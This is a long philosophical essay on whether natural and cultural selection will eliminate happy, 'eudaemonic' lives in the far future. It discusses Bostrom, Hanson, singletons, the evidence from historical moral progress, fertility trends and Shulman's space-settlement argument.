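An obvious objection to both scenarios is that natural selection has never removed the apparently useless things that animals and people do. Biologists explain this with costly signals. Only a fit peacock can sustain an extravagant tail, so a peahen that likes such tails gets a fit mate. Poetry, music and lavish parties may work in a similar way, and perhaps future minds will keep them for the same reason.

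Suppose a borrower gains $100 by convincing a lender that he is reliable. A lavish party costs a reliable borrower $60, but it costs an unreliable one $150 because he has to scrape the money together. Only reliable borrowers will throw parties, so lenders can trust the signal. Then an auditor offers to inspect any borrower's finances for $5. Reliable borrowers now hire the auditor instead of throwing parties.

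This is the best of Bostrom's three answers. Lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches as evidence of wealth, and direct inspection of minds could replace many other displays. But inspection works only for qualities that an auditor knows how to check. There is no agreed test for good taste, so future minds that want friends or collaborators with good taste might still want to hear candidates sing.

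He also points out that much display in nature serves to attract mates, which copied minds don't need. This argument seems weaker, because copied minds would still need to attract allies and customers, and countries have built roads and sent people to the Moon partly for prestige.

Bostrom's remaining answer is that costly displays need not be valuable. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth. Gang violence can be a display of toughness. Even if selection preserved signalling, the signals might be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song. Bostrom grants that valuable displays could survive, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that they won't, but the optimist needs grounds for confidence that they will.

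### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom uses "eudaemonic" for agents that stay conscious and keep up such interests. Fitness-maximisers, which spend everything on surviving, growing or copying themselves, could outcompete them in two senses. They might take the eudaemonic agents' resources until those agents died out. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth fell towards zero.

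Bostrom doubts that a shrinking minority could protect its property for ever. Even if it could, he thinks the outcome would be a disaster, because fitness-maximisers would have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. He had been less certain in *Existential Risks*, where he wrote that a falling share "may or may not" be a disaster, depending on how much potential was lost.

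The earlier wording seems better. If the eudaemonic agents' share falls from 100% to 10% while total wealth grows a hundredfold, they end up ten times richer. Bostrom says later in the paper that non-eudaemonic agents, such as property-owning robots without feelings, could be beneficial on balance if they enlarged the total enough. So the loss should be measured against what eudaemonic agents would have had without their rivals, rather than by their share alone. A slow-growing society might have left most of the resources untouched for a very long time.

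How bad the loss is also depends on whether value grows in proportion to resources. Someone who thinks a billion flourishing worlds are a billion times better than one will see confinement to a single world as nearly as bad as extinction, while someone who mainly wants good lives to continue somewhere will be much less troubled.

### Whether the winners deserve to win

Bostrom argues that being fitter would not make fitness-maximisers worthier owners of the world's resources. He doubts that many people would openly say it does, but he suspects that deference to the "natural order" leads some of them close to that view. As a counterexample, he imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogens would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call the outcome good.

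Hanson later defended a view that sounds like the one Bostrom rejects. In *Neo Social Darwinism*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that most things people want to promote long after their deaths need something to carry them forward, such as descendants, movements or customs. He says natural selection is our main account of which things last and what they tend to promote, so people with long-term goals should guess where evolution is going and look for ways to influence it.

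Hanson admits that this advice is "technically" only about means, so the plague doesn't count against it. A person who wants mammals to survive has good reason to study how the pathogen spreads. Bostrom's own proposal to change what is fit would probably qualify as neo-social Darwinism by this definition.

Hanson goes further, however, when he says that evolving well will seem "a lot like an ultimate end" to people who use his approach, because humans are bad at telling their most important means from their ends. He is predicting that people will get confused, and the plague example is a good way to clear up the confusion.

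He also thinks it makes much less sense to call morals independent of evolution now that we see each culture's morals as products of cultural evolution. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that this confuses how people arrive at a moral theory with the theory itself. The reader argued that cultures also learned physics by an evolutionary process, yet physics doesn't depend on evolution. Someone suggested in reply that, if so, a moral code's success is evidence that it is true, as with a theory in physics.

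But the comparison with physics is doubtful. Bridges built on bad physics tend to fall down, whereas a cruel moral code can spread because its followers have more children or fight better. Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019) classes violence as a "symmetric weapon", one that works as well for the bad side as for the good. When people settle disputes with such weapons, winning isn't evidence that the winning side is the good one.

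Hanson rejects the charge that he commits the naturalistic fallacy, the supposed mistake of defining goodness as some natural property. He says the same objection applies equally to any concrete claim about where moral value lies. He is right that one can ask "but is it good?" about happiness as well as about survival. But a person who values happiness can point to what it is like to be happy, and there is nothing comparable to point to in a pathogen's survival.

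Hanson says that his approach doesn't obviously recommend war or genocide, since aggression invites retaliation and its targets might have made good allies, but he concedes that he can't guarantee it never will. He also fears that cultures now face too little selection to stay healthy, which is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's fear about what selection will produce if nobody controls it. Hanson has written that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than "mass death and fragmentation".

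### Preventing bad variants, or making them unprofitable

Bostrom also rejects fatalism. He argues that evolution made people what they are, but that no fundamental principle stops them from steering what comes next. Adrian Bowyer had denied that people could do this in his letter about Sen. Bostrom suggests that they could try to stop fitness-maximisers from appearing, or change conditions so that eudaemonic agents do better.

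Random copying errors seem easy to prevent. Emulations could check every copy against the original before running it, and engineers could encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. But minds also change as they grow, learn, acquire new abilities and combine their modules, often in ways nobody can foresee. To prevent all dangerous change, a society might have to ban experiment and enhancement altogether, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized" world would be undesirable in itself.

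Some people alive today would probably copy themselves without limit and give up leisure if it helped them to spread. Bostrom sees no ethical and practical way to remove them from the population. Even a very thorough effort would only delay their spread. At a growth advantage of 1% a year, a type that starts as one part in a million becomes the majority in about 1,400 years. He therefore gives a supporting role to preventive measures, such as laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

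The more promising remedy is to change which types are fit. Laws and customs already influence who prospers, so a society that rewarded eudaemonic lives would be making them fit rather than propping up the "unfit". Banning outsourcing would be costly because it is often the most efficient way to get work done, so Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds.

Suppose that eudaemonic agents hold a tenth of a country's wealth and that their wealth grows 2% a year, while everyone else's grows 3%. A yearly tax of 0.1% on everyone else's wealth would pay for a subsidy worth 0.9% of the eudaemonic agents' wealth. Both groups would then grow at 2.9%, and the eudaemonic agents would keep their tenth. (This ignores the cost of collecting the tax and any effort people make to avoid it.)

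### Why markets might not be enough

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a eudaemonic life would survive if the people who value it simply paid for it themselves. Without such reasons, the need for taxes or subsidies isn't obvious, because governments don't normally have to discourage investment so that people will enjoy themselves.

Property may not be secure. Powerful fitness-maximisers could rob eudaemonic agents or influence governments to pass laws that favour fitness-maximisers. Each side could steal from the other, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain on balance. Even if existing property rights were perfectly enforced, they would not cover the resources in space that nobody owns yet, which Hanson's colonists race to claim.

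Values may not last either. If eudaemonic agents passed one thousandth of their wealth each year to heirs with other priorities, and none came back, their share of total wealth would halve in about 700 years, even if everyone's wealth grew at the same rate. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" as a partial defence. Before altering its own mind, an agent would give trusted friends, or a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if they judged that the earlier self would not have approved of it.

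Lastly, the survival of worthwhile life is a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. A million people may all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference. So each spends the money on something else, and the eudaemonic type disappears, although all of them would have preferred to pay into a common fund. This standard argument for public provision seems sound here as long as the people concerned care about the distant future.

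### From local protection to a singleton

A single country could adopt the tax and subsidy to protect its eudaemonic agents from competition with other citizens, but they would still be harmed by competition from countries that declined to do the same. In the example, the protective country grows at 2.9% and a rival with no eudaemonic agents grows at 3%. In the calculation with two competing types, the same gap cut a 99% share to 50% in about 4,600 years.

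Bostrom concludes that only a singleton can control evolution, because only a singleton has no competitors outside it. He adds that selection's effects could appear early. Leaders who foresaw that their protective policies would ruin them might drop those policies before a rival overtook them. Selection could also act quickly among minds that copy themselves quickly.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could leave most of daily life alone. Even a moral code might count as one, if its followers favoured one another enough to make joining worthwhile for everyone else.

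The weakest part of Bostrom's argument is the claim that a less productive power must lose. A country that protected a eudaemonic share of a thousandth of its wealth, instead of a tenth, would lag its rival by only 0.001% a year. If it started with 99% of the world's wealth, it would keep its majority for some 460,000 years. But it would have given up nearly everything to the fitness-maximisers at home, which may be what Bostrom calls a disaster, and protecting a larger share would make it lose ground to foreign rivals faster.

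Even a persistent gap matters only if faster growth lets a rival take something. Small and inefficient countries survive today partly because conquest is costly. A eudaemonic country could keep what it held, however productive its neighbours became, if every territory had an owner and defence were much easier than attack, as Hanson assumed for settled oases. Fast growers would still have an advantage in claiming new territory, but only until none was left.

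### Permanent alliances

Bostrom himself raises another difficulty in a section he calls a detour. If eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximisers fought over resources, they would probably form mixed coalitions, as states with different ways of life do now, rather than two opposing armies. Advanced minds might also be able to commit permanently to an alliance and prove it, perhaps by letting others scan and adjust their motives.

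Eudaemonic agents with something to offer could then bargain for a place in a coalition while it still needed members. If that coalition won, the agreement would stop its other members from abandoning them, even after they had become a burden. Plants and animals can't make such agreements, so the ecological rule that the less efficient of two competitors dies out need not apply to these agents.

Bostrom replies that the route would be wasteful and dangerous, and that the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, so it would be better to create one without the war. He seems right about the war, but his definition of a singleton is broad. In *What is a Singleton?*, he even counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share fundamentally the same values, and he says that all singletons can solve global coordination problems. If any lasting solution to global coordination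 counts as a singleton, then "only a singleton could control evolution" comes close to saying that a global coordination problem needs global coordination. This makes the claim more plausible but less informative, since it gives no reason to prefer a world government to a treaty.

### The danger of a permanent bad government

At the end of the 2004 paper, Bostrom admits that a singleton would increase some risks, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes "global and permanent". He adds that even if only a singleton can avoid catastrophe in the long run, which policies make sense now is a separate question.

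He explained the danger more fully a year later. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to better societies elsewhere. Bostrom wrote that none of these protections would work in a bad singleton, because "all the eggs are in one basket". Surveillance and mind control might make such a regime permanent. In *The Future of Humanity* (2007), he again mentions a political system that could use such powers to preserve the status quo.

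In Bostrom's account, competition between states puts governments at a disadvantage if they protect unproductive ways of life, but also if they stagnate or drive people out. A singleton removes both pressures. Whether this is a good trade depends partly on timing, because an oppressive world government could do its damage within a generation, while selection might take thousands of years, unless minds can be copied. Bostrom had warned in *Existential Risks* that such an evolutionary process might be impossible to stop once it had begun, which is a reason not to wait until the damage is visible.

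Later writers have looked for weaker forms of control that might be enough. Bostrom himself suggested that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies within its borders, so that people could still compare them. The singleton would, however, decide which to keep.

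## Whether past human progress is evidence about the future, from 2009

Bostrom argued mainly about what evolution might do next, and said less about the optimist's evidence that human life has already improved enormously. Over the last two centuries, life expectancy has more than doubled, average incomes have grown more than tenfold, and legal slavery has ended everywhere. This record is probably some evidence about the future, but how strong it is depends on what caused the progress.

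### Comparing explanations of the record

Suppose one explanation is that progress is robust, meaning that something in human societies pushes them towards better lives under most conditions. Another is that progress depends on conditions special to the last two centuries, such as an economy that grows much faster than the population. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the effect of the record on the odds between them:

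odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(record if robust) / P(record if special)

If the record has a probability of 0.9 under each explanation, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Another century of progress under the same conditions wouldn't help distinguish the explanations either, since we would expect it under both.

The record does count against a third explanation, that progress was a run of luck. The table starts with all three equally likely and supposes that luck would have produced such a record only one time in ten. (All these numbers are invented.)

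| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Probability of the record | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is robust | 33% | 0.9 | 47% |
| Progress depends on special conditions | 33% | 0.9 | 47% |
| Progress was luck | 33% | 0.1 | 5% |

So the optimist gains something. But the rival explanation gains just as much, and if it is true, progress may stop when conditions change.

To tell whether progress is robust or depends on the special conditions, we need to look at times and places where those conditions were missing. If progress is robust, lives should have improved even before 1800, when incomes in most places barely grew, and the gains should last through long slumps. Otherwise, the gains should be concentrated in growing economies and fade when growth ends.

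### What observers were always going to see

Part of the record could hardly have been different, because observers exist only where life has survived long enough to produce them. Bostrom asks us to suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life began, it died out before any creature could wonder about its origins. Everyone who did wonder would live on one of the remaining planets and look back on billions of years of success. They would see much the same thing if life nearly always succeeded. The long survival of life on Earth therefore favours neither hypothesis, since the probability of observing it is close to 1 under both.

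This reasoning is not entirely secure. Some philosophers think that a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, and that rule would make it much more probable that we live in a universe where life usually succeeds. Bostrom also allows that a closer study of evolutionary history might avoid the problem. If several unrelated lineages had come close to human intelligence, for instance, the need for observers wouldn't explain it, because one lineage would have been enough.

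The effect also explains less than it may seem to. It doesn't explain the abolition of slavery, because a world that still practised slavery would also have had plenty of people to look back on its past.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that people today judge past moral progress by values they got from that same history. If history had gone differently, people would probably have approved of that history too. An impression of steady moral improvement is therefore weak evidence of real improvement, since people would be likely to have it whether or not their values were right. This doesn't show that abolition wasn't progress.

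### How farming spread

The spread of agriculture, one of the largest changes in how people live, counts against the idea that progress is robust. Assadi uses it in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* to illustrate the effects of competition. Farming produced more food than hunting and gathering on the same land, so it supported more people. If a valley could feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the farmers would have a five-to-one advantage in a fight even if a poor diet left each of them half as strong as a forager. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

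Early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it, and Stone Age people had no way to choose for the whole species. He calls a similar future, in which competition drives change in a direction almost no one would have chosen, an evolutionary future. Such a future need not be bad, since the definition only concerns whether people chose it.

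Assadi claims only that this is a plausible reading of the archaeological and genetic evidence. Farming also led to cities, writing and eventually antibiotics, as an optimist can point out, but most of the improvement in ordinary people's health and income came about ten thousand years after farming began. Such a long delay would be surprising if there were a robust tendency towards better lives. Farming spread by feeding more people, so it would have spread even if nothing better had ever followed.

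### Growth that outran population

Income per head grows at the economy's growth rate minus the population's. If an economy grows 3% a year and its population grows 1%, incomes rise 2% a year and double in 35 years. If the population grew 3.5% a year instead, incomes would halve in about 140 years. For most of history the two rates were close, because extra food let more children survive.

The modern era is the exception, which Hanson calls a "dreamtime" in his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*. He argues that it can't last. If income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, while our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms. Hanson expects the groups that want the most children to eventually grow faster than the economy and bring incomes back near subsistence, unless strong central control prevents it.

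Most of the essay is about beliefs. Hanson thinks wealth protects people from the consequences of their mistakes, so they can live long and pleasant lives despite wildly false beliefs and values that don't help them survive. He expects our descendants to remember us as unusually deluded and to be amazed by our democracy, among other things. His argument is a problem for optimists even if they don't share his low opinion of democracy. If people can hold values like compassion and free speech because selection has weakened, the spread of those values since 1800 doesn't show that selection favours them.

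Bostrom had made a related point in 2004, writing that human nature is in an "evolutionary disequilibrium". A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would accept him, but hardly any men do. People evolved to want sex and to care for the children they have, which was enough to produce large families before reliable contraception. Bostrom thinks that if technology and society stopped changing, people would probably evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive aversion to birth control.

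Hanson and Bostrom revive the argument of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who held that population growth keeps workers poor. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, accepts that general poverty must eventually follow if population grows exponentially and resources grow only linearly, but argues that we need not assume either kind of growth. Since Malthus wrote, families in rich countries have shrunk as incomes rose. Hanson and Bostrom would reply that selection can restore exponential population growth by favouring whoever keeps having large families. A reader of Hanson's essay objected that rulers would restrict births wherever births caused them trouble, so crowded and uncrowded regions might exist side by side.

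Assadi argues that modern experience may also mislead people about competition because selection takes time. In the meantime, societies can seem free to live as they choose. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage, and constitutions and religions last for centuries without being obviously the most competitive ones available. In the calculation with two competing types, a type that began with 1% of all resources and grew 1% a year faster than its rival took 460 years to overtake it. If new technology changes which institution does best every 50 years, an institution with the same start and lead reaches only about 1.6% of resources before it loses its advantage. Assadi expects selection to catch up if technical change slows down or stops.

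This is convincing for slow processes such as conquest or differences in birth rates, but less so for imitation. A finance ministry can copy a rival's tax system within a few years, and a practice that spreads because others copy its successful users is spreading by selection. Selection may therefore have tested some modern institutions more than Assadi's argument suggests.

### What holds competition back

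In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) asked why competition hasn't already destroyed everything else that people value. Suppose every baker in a town closes on Sundays. If one starts opening, he takes customers from the rest, who must then open too or go out of business. Once they all open, each baker has about as many customers as before, but nobody has Sundays off. Alexander calls this a multipolar trap. Competition rewards whoever sacrifices some other value for an advantage, but the advantage disappears once everyone makes the same sacrifice.

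He names four things that limit the damage. Spare resources help, because a baker with savings can close on Sundays anyway. Physical limits help too, because a baker who never sleeps will burn the bread. Competitors also often have to please people, so bakers who compete for customers tend to make better bread. People can also coordinate, for instance by passing a law on Sunday trading.

Technology could remove the physical limits most directly, because machines such as automatic ovens don't need sleep. Workers who can copy themselves would use up the spare resources, as in Hanson's account of falling wages. Pleasing people would matter less if firms learned to manipulate what customers want, or if most customers weren't people. Technology could either strengthen or weaken coordination. Cheap monitoring makes agreements easier to enforce, but a new weapon might let one defector wreck them.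 Alexander hoped for an extreme form of coordination, in which a superintelligent machine that shares human values keeps competition under control.

His pessimism seems to depend on competition being close to perfect. In the textbook model of perfect competition, firms have nothing to spare beyond what they need to stay in business. Real firms, universities and governments often have a good deal of slack, and have kept it through centuries of rivalry. Someone who expects the slack to vanish needs a reason to think future competition will be much more severe, and the obvious candidate is the arrival of minds that can copy themselves.

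### The case that history has a direction

Optimists also have a causal explanation for progress. In *Nonzero* (2000), the journalist Robert Wright argued that history is full of situations in which both sides can gain, and that societies able to exploit them outgrow the rest. Two villages that trade salt for grain, for example, both eat better than two that raid each other. Writing, money and law let strangers cooperate on a larger scale, so groups whose members cooperate have an advantage over their rivals. This resembles Darwin's argument about loyal tribes, but trade also gives people a reason to treat outsiders decently.

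In *Moral Teleology* (2023), the philosopher Hanno Sauer defends the more ambitious claim that social change is biased towards moral improvement. He argues that each generation learns its norms from the one before, and that this process tends to favour morally better norms. In his account, growing societies have to cooperate with more outsiders and end up admitting them on fairer terms. Some people try new ways of living and show that an old prohibition was unnecessary. Scientific findings discredit prejudices, and institutions preserve the gains. Sauer doesn't think history has a final goal or that improvement is guaranteed.

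He begins with Ralph Waldo Emerson's observation that bad government tends to correct itself. A cruel governor's life isn't safe, excessive taxes yield no revenue, and juries won't convict under a bloodthirsty criminal code. These are good examples, but in each the rulers depend on the people they mistreat. A taxpayer can hide income, and a juror can vote to acquit. People whose cooperation nobody needs have much less protection.

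The long fall in homicide is probably the best numerical evidence for the optimists. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that England had more than 20 homicides a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages and about one in the twentieth century. The psychologist Steven Pinker made such figures famous in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). The medieval numbers are rough because they rely on patchy court records and guesses about population. Most of the fall came before 1800, so modern economic growth can't explain it. Historians often credit stronger states that suppressed private feuds, and those states had grown strong partly by fighting one another. If that is right, competition between states made daily life safer.

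The evidence about war is weaker. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed wars between states since 1823 and concluded in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from chance. Wars differ so much in size that one very large war can outweigh many decades of calm.

Abolition is hard to explain by competition alone. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery when slavery stopped being profitable, but Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic trade cost it about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. Britain nevertheless remained a leading power. A rich country can afford such a yearly loss, which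 is much easier to bear than an equal cut in the growth rate because it doesn't compound.

Forethought notes that British pressure also led many countries to give up slave trading and slave ownership, much as pressure from the American government led the Mormon Church to give up polygamy in 1890. Such pressure can spread a better practice, but it works equally well for a worse one if a powerful state favours it.

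### How much depends on present conditions

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell proposed that people's concern for outsiders depends on their surroundings. They reject the idea that evolution has permanently limited human sympathy to small groups. In their account, people tend to develop moral codes that favour their own group where outsiders bring disease, raids or competition for food. Once wealth and good institutions have removed those threats, people can extend their concern to foreigners and even to animals.

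If Buchanan and Powell are right, moral progress has a real cause but could reverse when the threats return. Their theory is therefore closer to the special-conditions explanation. But the conditions may partly sustain themselves, because societies that care about outsiders can cooperate to control epidemics and settle disputes, which keeps the threats away.

Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's paper, asked the corresponding question about government in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). States have existed for about five thousand years, and until very recently almost all of them were autocracies. If democracy spread because of industrial conditions, including governments' and employers' need for human labour, it may not outlast them. The long absence of democracy isn't decisive by itself, since antibiotics were also absent for thousands of years and nobody expects them to disappear for that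 reason. But people are much less sure why democracy spread than why antibiotics work.

Daron Acemoglu and three other economists estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per head by about 20% over 25 years. Other economists dispute the size of the effect. The estimate supports a positive covariance between good government and economic success in recent decades, but it comes from a period in which people did nearly all the work that machines couldn't, so it can't show that the covariance will last.

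Forethought considers three explanations of the recent movement towards liberal values, and none of them implies that past improvement makes further improvement likely. First, the movement may have been a single contingent event, and different values might have spread if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Second, liberal values may suit industrial and post-industrial economies but lose their advantage when human labour loses its value. Third, globalisation may have rewarded conformity, because countries with similar values find it easier to trade and avoid war.

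The essay also questions how much progress there has been. People slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, which did not exist in 1900. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of wellbeing, could add that smaller families have prevented a vast number of happy lives. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the country would now have over a billion people. Most readers will probably find this example unconvincing, but it shows how much judgments of progress depend on one's moral view.

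The methods that worked before may also fail on the remaining problems. Oppressed groups won many of their rights through strikes, protests and argument, but chickens can't organise. Engineers might also design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, which would still be wrong on some moral views. The gap in Sauer's mechanism reappears here, since there would be no rebellious taxpayers or stubborn jurors.

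Widespread agreement on health, wealth and autonomy also doesn't show that people are converging on the same values, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both vote for hospitals. With enough technology, though, the first might aim for constant bliss and the second for lives full of ambitious projects. Forethought compares people today to walkers who set out from the same spot and have gone ten metres. Their closeness now is little evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles.

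Forethought isn't wholly pessimistic. It thinks the best chance of a very good future is for people who still disagree to bargain with each other. That would be a reason for hope besides past improvement.

### Birth rates as a present test

People can already begin to check the claim that selection will bring back rapid population growth, which is unusual for a long-run prediction. So far, average fertility has fallen. The United Nations estimates that women worldwide had about five children each in the 1950s and have a little over two today. South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 in 2023. Hanson and Bostrom could reply that the average may fall for a long time while the groups that resist the trend are still small.

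Bostrom's main example was the Hutterites, a communal Christian sect in North America that rejected birth control and, according to a 1953 study, averaged nine children per woman. He also cited findings that Roman Catholic women had about 20% more children than women of other religions, and that university-educated women had 35% fewer than women with less than seven years of schooling. In 2009 Hanson named Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons as groups growing much faster than everyone else. In his later post *Our Big Oops*, he named the Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, and said both populations had been doubling every twenty years.

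Hutterite families have become much smaller since the 1950s, and the birth rate in Utah, where Mormons are the largest religious group, has fallen below the level needed to replace the population. Large families give a group a lasting advantage only if the children go on to have large families too.

The roughly 400,000 Amish in North America would pass eight billion in under three centuries if they kept doubling every twenty years. Hanson compares such groups to the early Christians, who he says took over the Roman Empire by growing this fast for three hundred years. But the Christians won many converts, while the Amish grow almost entirely by having children and keeping them. If each couple raises six children and all of them stay, the group triples every generation, but if four of the six leave, it doesn't grow at all. Most Amish children stay at present, but it is hard to know whether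 they still would if farmland ran short and their communities had to deal more with outsiders.

The Haredim are already about a seventh of Israel's population, and public subsidies help many of the men study religious texts instead of taking jobs. Other taxpayers can support a seventh of the country much more easily than they could support half of it. The group's growth rate therefore depends on its being a minority, and a government could lower that rate by changing the subsidies.

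Genes might carry a tendency towards large families even into the lives of children who leave their parents' religion, and Bostrom cited early evidence that genes influence how many children people have. Geneticists estimate the effect of selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. S is how far parents exceed the average when each parent is counted once per child, and h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes. Suppose women have two children on average, with a variance of two. Counted once per child, mothers then average three children, so S is 1. If h² is 0.1, selection raises the average by a tenth of a child per generation, or one child in about three hundred years.

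Such an effect would be too small to notice beside the fall of nearly three children per woman since the 1950s. It would matter in the long run only if the same genes kept raising birth rates as circumstances changed. For example, a gene that leads to larger families because its carriers forget to take contraceptive pills might have no effect once people use implants.

Measurements of current selection also find slow change. The economist Jonathan Beauchamp estimated in 2016 that selection in the United States was lowering the genetic tendency to stay in school by about a month and a half of education per generation. Actual schooling rose by several years over the twentieth century. Selection evidently still acts against a trait that many people value in rich societies, but changes in schools and incomes have far outweighed it.

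### The fear of too little selection

Hanson has come to see falling birth rates as a sign that selection on cultures is too weak. In *Our Big Oops* he compares humanity to a driver who must notice bends and turn in time to stay on the road. He argues that cultures pick up harmful habits by chance, and that selection has to remove them faster than new ones arrive. This requires many different cultures, and the badly adapted ones must fail often enough.

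Hanson thinks these conditions held three hundred years ago. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures changed slowly and faced war, famine and disease, and when one went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, most have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single global elite culture. Cultures now rarely die, and activists push for large changes that have little to do with survival. Differences in birth rates are the main pressure left, and they take centuries to have much effect. Firms and technologies still compete fiercely, so Hanson's worry is about shared norms that one person can't easily change.

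He expects world population and the economy to peak and decline, after which innovation will gradually stop. Small, fertile and insular religious groups would take over within a few centuries, become rich and peaceful, and then drift too.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of one of his talks, starts from the claim that evolution between species matters more for adaptation than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. Many biologists would dispute the claim about species, since they attribute most adaptations to selection among members of the same species. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson explain small families differently. People copy those with high status, and in modern societies people often gain status through long education and demanding careers, which leave less time for children. On this account, small families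 spread because people readily copy the habit, even though it leaves them with fewer descendants. So low birth rates may come from strong selection among habits and needn't mean that selection on culture has stopped.

Hanson suspects that wealth and safety have let people return to the ways of their foraging ancestors, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less war and domination. If so, much of what people call moral progress happened because selection relaxed, and its history gives little reason to expect selection to preserve it. Yet he also calls the older process, which worked through famine and war, a "road of progress". That description makes sense if progress means staying adapted, but the process did little for the people who starved.

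Hanson acknowledges that his remedies have drawbacks. Splitting the world into many insular cultures would slow innovation, and reviving poverty, war and disease might restore selection, but with what he calls "obviously severe costs". He was still arguing his case in September 2026, in a post titled "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift".

To people who don't mind being maladaptive, Hanson repeats the point from *Neo Social Darwinism* that long-term goals need something lasting to carry them. This won't persuade people who care only about their own lifetimes, but if he is right about selection, there may be fewer of them in the long run.

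## The reply that selection favours patience, from 2012

If people who care only about their own lifetimes do become rarer, those who remain should care about the distant future, and some of them may want it to be happy. This suggests a reply to the Darwinian objection, probably the strongest one. If kind people lose because they spend on kindness what their rivals spend on growth, they could instead grow as fast as their rivals now and be kind later.

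Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run future, worked this out for the settlement of space in 2012. Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, applied it to selection in general. (Christiano later became well known for his research on making AI systems safe.)

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for vast numbers of people with rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and their colonies contain little happiness or even a surplus of misery. In Hanson's model of the race to settle space, the Eudaimonians would lose their place at the front if they spent any resources on happiness.

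Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians can behave like Locusts until nothing is left to claim. Both civilisations send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Once the Eudaimonian probes have reached the most distant galaxies within range, they stop expanding and start producing happy lives.

The plan's only disadvantage is the extra weight of an instruction to switch. Every probe already needs a guidance program, star maps and an enormous technical library, and Shulman guesses that the instruction would add perhaps one part in a billion to this data. It could be very short, since it might only require the probe to obey orders that arrive later. Most of a probe's mass is engine, fuel and shielding, so he supposes that the extra data might slow it by one part in a trillion. In the time the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would then travel 9,999,999,999.99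 light-years.

Near the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would arrive less than four days late. One meteorite or an unusually long hop between stars could delay them far more. The figures are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If the slowdown were a million times worse, the delay would still be only about 10,000 years, too short for the Locusts to get around in front of the Eudaimonians across most of the sky.

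In an endless universe with stars everywhere, any delay would eventually be fatal, because the faster civilisation would surround the slower one. But the expansion of our universe carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe can follow. Only galaxies within some billions of light-years are reachable, so the race ends before a tiny delay can add up to much. Shulman concludes that the two civilisations might split the reachable universe about evenly, which could be half as good as a universe without Locusts.

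He also expects the Eudaimonians to waste less. They gain from burning a star's worth of fuel only if it wins them more than a star's worth of resources elsewhere. They would therefore burn it early in the race, when it might secure thousands of stars, but not near the end, when it could secure none. A Locust colony would keep burning fuel even then, and might dismantle whole clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that help the front move a trillionth faster.

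Between these extremes, the Locusts have an advantage. If burning one star wins half a star on average, they will burn it and the Eudaimonians won't, so the Eudaimonians will lose some territory. By their own standards, the Eudaimonians are still better off, because they keep a whole star instead of half of one.

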